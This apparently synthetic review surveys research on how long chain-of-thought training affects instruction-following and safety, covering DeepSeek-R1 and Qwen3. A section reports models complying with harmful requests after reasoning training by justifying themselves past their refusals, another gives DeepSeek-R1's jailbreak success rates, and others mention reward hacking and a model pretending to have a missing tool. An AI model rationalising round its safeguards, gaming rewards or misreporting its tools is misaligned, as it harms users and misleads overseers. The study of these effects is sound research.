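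To see what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues measured how well the trained 1.7B and 14B models predicted the teacher's text in 11 long examples. The 14B model gave a higher probability than the 1.7B model to 89.2% of the tokens. The gap was often largest on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small model could follow a calculation but was much worse at predicting when the teacher would change direction.

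Parameter count is only a rough guide to which models benefit. The 20B InternLM's IFEval score fell, while the 8B Qwen3's rose. The models also differ in what they learned in pretraining, which Ren and colleagues treat as part of a model's capability.

### Learning rate and the starting model

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that many reported losses come from learning rates that are too high. They trained small models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with short written reasoning, and selected the version that did best on the medical test. They then averaged each model's scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding test, leaving out the coding test for Gemma3-4B because it scored below 50% on that test before training.

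| Model | Medical score, low rate | Medical score, high rate | General score, low rate | General score, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

The high learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶) was five times the low one (10⁻⁶). On average, it raised scores on the medical test by 2.4 points and lowered scores on the general tests by 31 points.

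Ren and colleagues got the opposite result. When they cut the learning rate to a fifth for a single pass over the long maths reasoning, Qwen3-14B's IFEval score ended at 40.5 instead of 54.3. After a second pass at the lower rate, the model had still not recovered from the dip: it scored only 41.6, and its responses averaged over 20,000 tokens.

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of this contradiction. Lin and colleagues began with models that already did well on the general tests, such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so small steps preserved an existing ability. Ren and colleagues began with base models that first had to learn to reason at length and then to finish. Small steps prolonged the period in which these models could reason at length but not finish.

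This explanation is likely but not proven, because the experiments differ in other ways. Medical calculations need far less reasoning than competition maths. The batches were also 16 times as large in the maths experiment, so the learning rates aren't directly comparable. The two teams agree more about the length of training than it first appears. Lin and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes, and Gemma3-4B did best on the medical test after about 12 at the low rate. A direct test would train a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same long reasoning at several rates.

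Lin and colleagues also offer a reason why CoT data needs more care than bare answers. In simplified form, their theorem gives the largest step size λ that keeps the general loss below a tolerance ε:

$$\lambda_{\max} \propto \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}$$

Here *s* is the expected number of tokens per example that the model gives a low probability. If a bare label had one such token and a written explanation had 25, the safe step for the explanation would be a fifth as large. The theorem gives a guarantee under simplifying assumptions and doesn't predict the actual loss, but it fits their experiment on classifying products in a shop's search results. The higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one when the targets were labels alone, but worse when they included reasoning.

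If unlikely tokens cause much of the damage, giving them less weight should help. Lin and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by

$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

where *p* is the model's current probability for the token and τ adjusts to the difficulty of the batch. With τ at 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01. At the high learning rate, this raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the medical score from 55.8 to 54.2. The low rate without any reweighting still preserved far more, at 69.2.

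Other studies also find large declines in models that start with stronger general abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models scored on average 33.2 points lower on general abilities than their parent models. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), Llama3-8B-Instruct trained on the LIMO maths solutions got worse in all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Engineering fell the most, by 12.0%, and even maths fell by 0.9%. Like Lin and colleagues, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that higher learning rates could bring larger gains on a new task but substantial losses elsewhere, in this case for Llama-3.1-8B.

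All eleven of Ren and colleagues' base models improved on the same MMLU-Pro test, but some of that improvement came from an extremely low start. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.3% before training, below the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten options, so it was clearly not producing usable answers. Ren and colleagues distinguish such cases from a real dip and recovery.

### Why one teacher's traces transfer worse than another's

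Models trained on correct reasoning from two good teacher models can turn out very different. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same set of about 500,000 maths problems. They trained four base models on each teacher's reasoning and averaged the results of five maths tests.

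| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did worse than those trained on gpt-oss's, even though they fitted their training text better. Their training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss students. Training for up to three times as long did not close the gap, and neither did allowing longer responses in the tests.

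Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the teachers reason. DeepSeek-R1 often switches to an alternative idea before it has worked out the current one, while gpt-oss tends to follow one line of deduction to its end. DeepSeek-R1's text also contains more tokens that are very easy to predict, which lowers the average loss without teaching the student how to choose its next step. The students learned their teacher's pattern, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1 often got sidetracked by alternative ideas.

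Two interventions support this account. When Li and colleagues deleted random steps from the training text, the students of gpt-oss got much worse, but the students of DeepSeek-R1 barely changed and sometimes improved. Many of DeepSeek-R1's steps were evidently unnecessary. They then removed the DeepSeek-R1 examples that branched most often, and the average score on the five tests rose by up to 3.6 points despite the smaller dataset.

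All five tests are in maths, so the experiment doesn't show which teacher does less harm to instruction-following. Ren and colleagues partly answer that question. They repeated their main training with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-32B, but did not try gpt-oss. Final IFEval scores changed little, from 68.9 to 66.0 for the 14B model and from 56.6 to 57.9 for the 8B model.

### Compliance with harmful requests

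Ren and colleagues also gave the models 300 harmful requests in ten categories. GPT-4.1 graded each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a safety failure. The maths training contained nothing harmful. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Training data | Complied with harmful request | Self-justifying reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Solution only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
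| With reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Training with reasoning traces led the model to comply with about 100 more of the 300 requests than before. Training on solutions alone led it to comply with about 10 more, which may be due to chance. Compliance also rose sharply in Qwen3-8B and InternLM after training with reasoning traces, and much less after training without them.

Better writing can't explain this result, although it might earn a model more grades of 5 by making its harmful answers more complete. The solution-only model had the best AlpacaEval score of the three but complied hardly more often than the base model.

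For the last column in the table, Ren and colleagues searched the responses for certain kinds of phrase, such as an appeal to educational purposes or a legal caveat followed by a decision to go ahead. They counted a response if it had more than two such phrases. The base model often refused at once in a sentence or two. After training with reasoning, it typically began with a warning, gave reasons to treat the request as legitimate, and then complied with caveats.

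### Did the model learn to persist past obstacles?

Ren and colleagues suggest that this is a form of generalisation. In their account, long reasoning on maths teaches a model to keep trying other approaches when one fails. They suggest that when the model gets a harmful request, it treats its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle, and a long thinking section gives it room to find a way round it.

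The matched datasets support the idea well. Both versions contain only answered questions, so a general habit of answering everything cannot explain why their effects on compliance differ. Something in the thinking sections caused most of the rise in compliance. The idea also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that models trained to reason were more likely to pretend to have a missing tool than to report that it was missing.

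The evidence for persistence in particular is much weaker. Across checkpoints of the model trained with reasoning, self-justifying phrases and compliance rose together (a correlation of 0.979). But there were only a handful of checkpoints, and many things change together during training. Longer responses also have more chances to contain three of the listed phrases. In the solution-only model, such phrases became five times as common while compliance barely changed, so the phrases alone do not produce compliance.

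A simpler explanation is that the training changed how responses begin. If a base model's refusal depends on opening with words like "I'm sorry", then teaching it to open every response with a thinking section would remove the refusal before any obstacle came up. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a general drive to persist.

Existing data could help separate these explanations. If persistence is the cause, reasoning with many failed attempts and fresh starts should raise compliance more than direct reasoning does. Li and colleagues' two sets of traces differ in just this way, and both have a thinking section. If models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss traces complied with harmful requests equally often, the opening would be the more likely cause. Countdown offers another check, because its reasoning consists almost entirely of retrying after failure. Ren and colleagues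 trained five models on it but did not report how they responded to harmful requests.

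## The same model with thinking on and off

Training on long reasoning changes a model's parameters and makes the model write out its reasoning before each answer. Either change could weaken instruction-following. Researchers can isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning by giving one model the same requests with thinking on and off, which keeps the parameters fixed.

When the same model is tested with and without reasoning, the drop in instruction-following varies widely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct met 75.2% of IFEval's requirements when it answered directly, but only 59.0% when a prompt told it to reason first. Qwen3 models, which have a built-in thinking mode, scored at most 3.5 points lower with it on. Neither comparison measures how much earlier reasoning training had weakened instruction-following by changing the model's parameters.

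### Prompting models to reason

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave each model the same requests twice, once as written and once inside a prompt that told it to think step by step about the constraints. (A different Li led the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.) The model had to label its reasoning "THINK" and its answer "ANSWER". For IFEval, the score was the share of requirements met, under a lenient rule that allows small formatting differences.

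They also used ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 requests whose constraints depend on one another. For example, a constraint may apply only if some condition holds. If a response fails one constraint, it also fails every constraint that depends on it. The benchmark scores responses using both rules and a judge model.

Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The preprint lists separate scores for 14, and the table shows seven of them.

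| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 76.9 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

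Thirteen of the 14 models scored lower on IFEval with the reasoning prompt, and all 14 scored lower on ComplexBench. The average drop on IFEval was 5.6 points. A model's loss on one test did not reliably predict its loss on the other. For example, Llama-3-8B lost 16.2 points on IFEval but only 0.9 on ComplexBench.

The prompt calls for a set layout as well as reasoning, and a weak model may get the labels wrong. Two of the 14 models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and normally write their reasoning even without the prompt, so for them the comparison isn't between reasoning and no reasoning.

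Li and colleagues also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on, and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version scored lower in both pairs. The DeepSeek models also differ in training, and the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled.

### Four patterns

Li and colleagues read the responses to all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what reasoning changed. They found two common ways in which reasoning helped and two in which it hurt, and illustrated each with responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

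Reasoning sometimes helped a model meet requirements about structure and exact wording. One prompt asked for the name of a fashion company in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request first. Claude repeated the request only when it reasoned. Another prompt required a cover letter to end with a set phrase and nothing else. Claude added a full stop when it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it noted that nothing should follow the phrase and left the full stop out.

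In other cases, the model focused on content and neglected a simple rule. Asked for a hotel advertisement, Claude had to repeat the request and use no commas. After reasoning, it copied one more sentence than it had when answering directly, and that sentence contained a comma. In the last pattern, the model adds something helpful that breaks a constraint. The example is an Italian haiku with no commas, for which Claude planned its vocabulary and syllables in English before writing the poem.

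Two of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In the fashion example, the reasoning never mentions the need to repeat the request, so it is hard to credit the reasoning with the improvement. The reasoning also settles on the name "Cipher", while the answer proposes "Thread". In the haiku example, the finished poem has no commas, but the response failed because the checker counted commas in the reasoning. Li and colleagues say they scored only the answer. If this happened often, part of the measured loss comes from scoring errors rather than worse answers.

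### Constraint attention

Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the constraints, much as the distance explanation for MathIF proposes. They measured this with constraint attention, the average attention weight on the prompt tokens that state the constraints:

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Here *C* is the set of constraint tokens, and *a* is the weight that layer *l* gives to token *j* when the model writes token *t*. If five constraint tokens together receive 10% of the weight, constraint attention is 0.02. Li and colleagues averaged this over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the reasoning, and subtracted the result with reasoning from the result without it:

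$$\Delta\beta^{(l)} = \bar{\beta}^{(l)}_{\text{direct}} - \bar{\beta}^{(l)}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

A positive value means that the model attended less to the constraints after reasoning. In two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the value was positive for most prompts. On average, the value was larger when reasoning lowered the score than when reasoning raised it, especially in the early and middle layers.

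Some drop in attention to the constraints is almost inevitable, because the reasoning tokens take a share of it. The difference between failures and successes is more informative, because low attention and broken constraints tend to occur together, which might help a developer predict failures.

The correlation between low attention to the constraints and failures to follow them does not show that low attention causes the failures. A prompt with several awkward constraints could produce both. A failure could also lower attention, since a model that has already written past a required closing phrase may attend less to that requirement for the rest of its answer, which lowers the average. To test for a cause, researchers would have to raise attention to the constraints while the model writes its answer and check whether it then follows them.

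The correlation between reasoning length and the change in IFEval score was weak in all 13 models for which the paper reports it, ranging from −0.18 to +0.15. This is evidence against dilution by the reasoning as the main cause, since longer reasoning should then do more harm.

### Remedies and the option of not reasoning

Li and colleagues tried four remedies:

- **Worked examples:** The prompt includes three or four requests with corrected reasoning and answers.
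- **Self-reflection:** The model checks its first answer against the constraints and revises it if necessary.
- **Self-selective reasoning:** The model first decides whether reasoning would help with the request.
- **Classifier-selective reasoning:** A separate model makes that decision. Li and colleagues trained one classifier for each model on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

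The table gives the 14 models' average scores on IFEval, calculated from the published results. The last column counts the models that scored higher than they did when answering directly.

| Method | Average score | Models above their direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.2 | – |
| Reasoning prompt | 59.6 | 1 |
| Worked examples | 51.2 | 2 |
| Self-reflection | 63.7 | 7 |
| Self-selective reasoning | 58.9 | 1 |
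| Classifier-selective reasoning | 64.5 | 3 |

The classifier recovered most of the loss, but on average it did no better than never using the reasoning prompt. Each model needs its own classifier, so this remedy makes sense mainly for a system that also handles problems where reasoning helps. The classifiers were right about 75% to 92% of the time in validation. But Li and colleagues labelled ties as cases for answering directly, so if most prompts are ties, a classifier that never chose reasoning would also be right most of the time.

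Self-reflection was the only remedy that raised many models above their direct scores. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 63.6 to 74.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.6 to 92.1. But self-reflection requires a second response to every request, and it lowered the scores of the weakest Llama and Qwen models even more than the reasoning prompt had. On ComplexBench, 10 of the 14 models scored lower with self-reflection than with the reasoning prompt.

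On IFEval, models were poor at selecting when to reason. They chose reasoning in most cases where it would help, but also in many where it would not. Three Llama models scored exactly the same as with the reasoning prompt, which suggests that they almost always chose to reason. Self-selection worked better on ComplexBench, where every model scored higher than with the reasoning prompt. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rose from 60.3 to 66.7, about the same as its direct score of 66.5.

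### Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off

A built-in thinking mode allows a cleaner comparison because the user's request stays the same and only a signal in the chat format changes. Senthil Kumar (*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, 2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval in both modes and removed the thinking section before scoring the responses. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which a model met every requirement.

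| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Many more prompts switched between pass and fail than the small net changes show. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B passed 26 prompts it had failed with thinking off and failed 29 it had passed, a net loss of three out of 541. A paired test on the switched prompts can show whether a net loss is larger than chance would produce. Some prompts would probably switch after any harmless change to the input, so reasoning may not have caused all of these switches.

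Huan and colleagues reported a far larger gap for the released Qwen3-14B, nearly 48 points. The two evaluations clearly used different settings, since even the scores with thinking off differ, and the way long responses were marked could explain much of the larger gap.

Thinking doesn't always lower the overall score. In four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, it changed the pass rate by 0 to +3.33 points, while 19% to 24% of prompts switched between passing and failing.

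### Which constraints gained and which lost

IFEval's 25 kinds of requirement reacted differently to thinking. Five generally gained or held steady in Qwen3:

- the number of words
- how often a given letter appears
- the minimum number of highlighted sections
- the number of placeholders, such as "[address]"
- the number of paragraphs, combined with a set first word for one of them

Nine consistently lost:

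- all capitals or all lowercase (two kinds)
- no commas
- quotation marks around the whole response
- an exact closing phrase
- repeating the request
- two separate responses
- a postscript
- a required language

Senthil Kumar labels five of the constraints "Planning", because they involve keeping track of the whole response, and nine "Precision", because one stray token can break them. Pooled over the five Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate on Planning constraints by 5.3 points and lowered it on Precision constraints by 8.5 points. Thinking did not consistently help or hurt the other 11.

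Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so these Qwen3 averages were bound to have opposite signs. The real test is applying the same groups to the four Hunyuan models, where Planning rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points and Precision fell by 5.3 to 9.6. The split therefore holds in a second model family, but the group names are only a rough description. For example, getting the number of bullet points right also requires planning, but it showed no stable gain.

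The results partly conflict with the patterns Li and colleagues describe. Their examples of reasoning helping include repeating a request and ending with an exact phrase, but thinking made Qwen3 worse on both constraints. They also list word limits among the rules that reasoning neglects, but Qwen3 did better on word counts with thinking on. Single examples show that reasoning can help or hurt with a constraint, but not which effect is more common.

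### Longer answers and failures of execution

Thinking can also change the length of the final answer, and a longer answer has more chances to include a comma or a stray capital. The average answer grew by 11 to 67 words, depending on the model, though the median grew only in the 1.7B model. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%, 20% or 30%, the loss on Precision constraints shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3. Scores on Planning constraints still rose by 3.6 to 4.7 points.

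Length may explain less of the loss than this suggests. The matched pairs made up only 24% to 58% of the data, and they left out the cases where thinking changed the answer most. Matching by length would also remove many failures that themselves change the length, such as when a model forgets to repeat the request and so writes a shorter answer.

Senthil Kumar also checked whether the reasoning discussed the constraint, scoring its relevance with a model trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. For Planning constraints, relevance had almost no correlation with success (0.02). Average relevance was 1.28 where thinking turned a failure into a pass, and highest, at 2.82, where it turned a pass into a failure, although there were only 39 such failures. In those cases the model apparently failed to carry out what it had discussed, rather than forgetting the constraint.

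Part of the difference between the modes arises before the model writes any reasoning. Senthil Kumar tested this with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. For each constraint that the model met in one mode but not the other, the experiment copied values from the passing run as it read the prompt into the failing run at one layer, then generated a new response. In 52% of the 156 Precision failures and 31% of the 59 Planning failures, at least one such patch repaired the failure.

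The repaired Precision failures occurred with thinking on, and the patches came from runs with thinking off. This suggests that the signal to think already changes how the model processes the request. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning text itself, because a patch might work by making the model skip or shorten its thinking. Some repairs may also be due to chance, since any disturbance changes the response.

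### Models that reason with thinking switched off

An on/off comparison assumes that a model stops reasoning when thinking is off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, including three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. A judge model checked the text around the final answer for at least one explicit inference step. Its decisions matched human annotators' 98.8% of the time.

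The table shows the percentage of responses that contained such a step, first with thinking off and then with an added instruction to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning". For Gemini-3-Flash, the lowest available setting was minimal thinking.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, direct answer requested |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
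| Maths without answer options | 99.7 | 62.0 |

Switching thinking off removed the separate thinking section, but on maths questions without answer options the models nearly always showed their working in the answer. The question's format matters as well as its subject. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers so that Qwen3-32B only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, the share of responses with explicit inference fell from 87% to 37%.

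When thinking is off, showing the working breaks a rule only if the model has been told to answer directly. On the maths questions, the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled gave the answer alone only about 40% of the time. The direct-answer instruction also lowered their accuracy by about 15 points, so the models may write the steps because they need them to reach the right answer. Lei and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show how much of this behaviour comes from CoT data.

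With thinking off, a model often still reasons through maths problems, but it does so in the answer and more briefly than it would in a separate thinking section. Comparing the two modes can therefore understate the effect of reasoning, and the working in the answer may itself break a word limit. The problem may be smaller on IFEval, where many prompts ask for letters, poems or advertisements, but Lei and colleagues did not test such requests.

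### What the switch leaves in place

Switching thinking off does not restore the parameters that the model had before reasoning training. If *S* is the score on a test of instruction-following, the total change is

$$S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{before}} = (S_{\text{off}} - S_{\text{before}}) + (S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{off}})$$

The first term on the right is the change that remains with thinking off, and the second is the effect of turning thinking on in the trained model. Senthil Kumar's experiment measures only the second. Qwen3-8B's 1.3-point loss would be the same whether the earlier training had raised or lowered its score by 20 points.

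Prompting and training can each lower a model's score substantially. Li and colleagues lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 16.2 points with a prompt, without changing its parameters. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths solutions that had no thinking section, and its score fell by almost 28 points. Switching thinking off could not recover that loss.

The effect of reasoning training and the effect of turning thinking on also depend on each other, because training affects how well a model uses its reasoning. Qwen3's developers trained it to answer with thinking on and off, which may be why thinking lowers its instruction-following scores so little. Llama-3-8B has no thinking mode and had to follow an unfamiliar prompt. To measure both effects, researchers need to score the same model before reasoning training, then again afterward with thinking on and off.

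## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 measured after each training stage

After training on long CoT, developers of released models usually add stages that train on everyday requests, explicit constraints and human preferences. A few teams publish scores after each stage. DeepSeek-R1's final IFEval score was 11 points higher than that of its last reasoning-only version, and Qwen3-32B's rose by 12 points over its last two stages. Over the same stages, AIME scores rose by 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 and fell by 2 for Qwen3-32B.

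### Five versions of DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report scores for five models:

- **R1-Zero:** RL alone, on maths, coding and other problems with checkable answers.
- **Dev1:** SFT on a few thousand examples of long CoT.
- **Dev2:** Dev1 plus RL on reasoning problems.
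- **Dev3:** SFT on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and translation.
- **R1:** Dev3 plus RL on both reasoning problems and general requests.

The table also includes DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model they share, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary instruction-tuned model built from that base. The base model's AIME score comes from the start of R1-Zero's training.

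| Model | Training started from | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | – | 58.6 | – | 15.6 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| V3 | V3-Base | 86.1 | 70.0 | 39.2 |

### Did the first SFT stage trade maths for obedience?

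Guo and colleagues compare R1-Zero with Dev1, which scores 25 points higher on IFEval and 19 points lower on AIME. This would reverse the usual pattern, with long CoT data improving constraint-following and harming maths. They describe Dev1's reasoning as partly degraded and attribute this to the dataset's small size.

But both SFT stages started from V3-Base, according to the article's supplement, so Dev1 is not a further-trained R1-Zero. R1-Zero only supplied the raw text for Dev1's training data. Compared with V3-Base, Dev1 scored 13 points higher on IFEval and 43 points higher on AIME. It scored lower than R1-Zero at maths because it had not yet had any RL.

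Ren and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B-Base followed constraints better after SFT on long maths reasoning. In both cases, the base model could learn to answer requests from text that an instruction-tuned model had shaped. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and the DeepSeek team kept the correct, readable ones. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the reasoning in a more natural style and added a clear worked solution, because R1-Zero gave only the final result after its reasoning.

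The clearest loss of constraint-following in the table came from RL, without any CoT data. R1-Zero scored 12 points lower on IFEval than V3-Base. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because a base model's score depends heavily on how the request is presented. Huan and colleagues, however, saw no such loss after RL on maths.

The length of training may explain the difference. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, while Ren and colleagues' RL runs, which did not lower IFEval scores, lasted 640. DeepSeek penalized the model during RL for moving away from a reference model, but replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift from V3-Base but did not keep it close.

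R1-Zero may also have scored low on AlpacaEval because the judge saw only the text after the reasoning. If R1-Zero wrote as little there for everyday requests as it did for maths problems, the judge had very little to assess.

### General data and preference rewards

RL on reasoning problems barely changed how well the model followed constraints. Dev2 scored 15 points higher than Dev1 on AIME, while its IFEval score differed by only about two prompts out of 541. Its score on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended answer quality, fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

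For Dev3, the team went back to V3-Base and trained it on the larger dataset, using Dev2 to write the reasoning examples. The 6-point IFEval gain from Dev2 to Dev3 is therefore a difference between two separately trained models. Guo and colleagues attribute Dev3's higher AlpacaEval score to the general data, which made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens because its answers were much shorter.

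Some of the general examples were themselves CoT data. For certain requests, DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its reasoning before the answer, and human annotators checked the result. Simple requests such as "hello" got a direct reply. The team found that this reasoning helped the model interpret requests, partly by drawing attention to format constraints. They give no separate scores for this effect, but the finding suggests that CoT data can help improve instruction-following when the reasoning is about what the user asked for.

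The last stage brought the largest gain in open-ended answer quality. It ran for 1,700 steps, but only the final 400 included general requests and rewards based on human preferences. The AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points, IFEval by 5.2 and AIME by 1.7, so the general training did not visibly reduce performance in competition maths.

The team kept the general part short because, when they trained for longer on the reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The model had learned to raise its reward in ways that did not make it better, a problem known as reward hacking.

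R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much instruction-following R1 lost relative to alternative training. R1 scored 2.8 points lower on IFEval, a difference of about 15 prompts that could be due to chance. It scored 17.6 points higher on AlpacaEval and about twice as high on AIME.

R1 handled harmful requests much worse than V3. The DeepSeek team tested both models on 1,120 safety questions, without the separate filter that the company uses in its own service. V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions and R1 to 25.2%. When the team added text designed to get round the models' safeguards, the rates were 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. R1's last training stage rewarded safe answers, but this evidently did not prevent the problem. Guo and colleagues report no safety scores for the earlier versions, so it is unclear whether the long CoT data caused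 it, as it did in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

### Qwen3's four stages

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe a different sequence, in which each stage continues from the one before:

1. **Long-CoT cold start:** SFT on maths, coding, science and logic problems, with reasoning written by QwQ-32B. The team removed requests for general writing and kept both the dataset and the training short.
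2. **Reasoning RL:** RL on 3,995 difficult problems with checkable answers.
3. **Thinking mode fusion:** SFT on a mixture of responses with reasoning and direct answers, so that one model can give either.
4. **General RL:** RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including following constraints, using tools and answering open-ended requests.

Qwen3's third training stage combines answers that include reasoning with direct answers. A flag in the request, "/think" or "/no_think", sets which kind the model gives, and direct answers follow an empty thinking section. Boizard and colleagues had suggested such explicit control for models trained on both. The direct answers cover coding, creative writing, translation, instruction-following and other tasks.

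To protect the model's reasoning during this stage, the team had the stage 2 model answer the stage 1 questions again and kept the good responses as reasoning examples. This may not be enough, since SFT on a fixed set of the starting model's own answers still caused forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Only the largest Qwen3 models went through all four stages. The models with up to 14 billion parameters, and one with 30 billion, were distilled from the larger models, so the stage results below do not apply to them.

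### What Qwen3-32B gained and gave up

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B after the second, third and fourth training stages. Multi-IF tests whether a model follows constraints across several turns and eight languages. In LengthCtrl, an in-house test, the model must produce creative writing of a given length.

| Test | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 3, direct | Stage 4, direct |
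|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

With thinking on, IFEval and Multi-IF scores each rose by about 12 points over the last two stages. AIME scores fell by 2.4 points, mostly in stage 3, and LiveCodeBench scores fell by 2.7 points, with declines in both stages.

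The drop in the AIME score equals less than one of the 30 questions. Yang and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each question, which removes most of the luck in a single attempt, but a different set of questions might not give the same result. Coding scores fell similarly, which makes a small real loss more likely.

Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems. They say they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. Shorter reasoning could also have weakened this ability, since their largest model scored higher on maths and coding when it had more tokens for thinking. Comparing reasoning length after each stage would test this.

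After stage 4, the model was still worse at controlling length with thinking on than with direct answers. It scored 14 points lower on LengthCtrl with thinking on, although its IFEval score was slightly higher.

The table can't show whether long CoT data had harmed constraint-following, because it has no scores for the base model or for the model after stage 1. The IFEval score of 73.0 after stage 2 could be either a drop or an improvement.

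### Apertus 1.5 (2026)

Apertus 1.5, a more recent model, shows much the same pattern. A group led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it in October 2026 with its weights, data and training code. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports results for versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both went through SFT, RL with checkable rewards and preference training with DPO. The 8B model was then trained to follow a published charter of principles, in a stage called SDPO.

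Unlike DeepSeek and Qwen, the group had no RL stage limited to reasoning. Its RL data combined 100,000 maths problems, 80,000 prompts containing constraints, and coding problems. Scores are with thinking off unless marked otherwise in the table. HumanEval tests how well a model writes Python functions.

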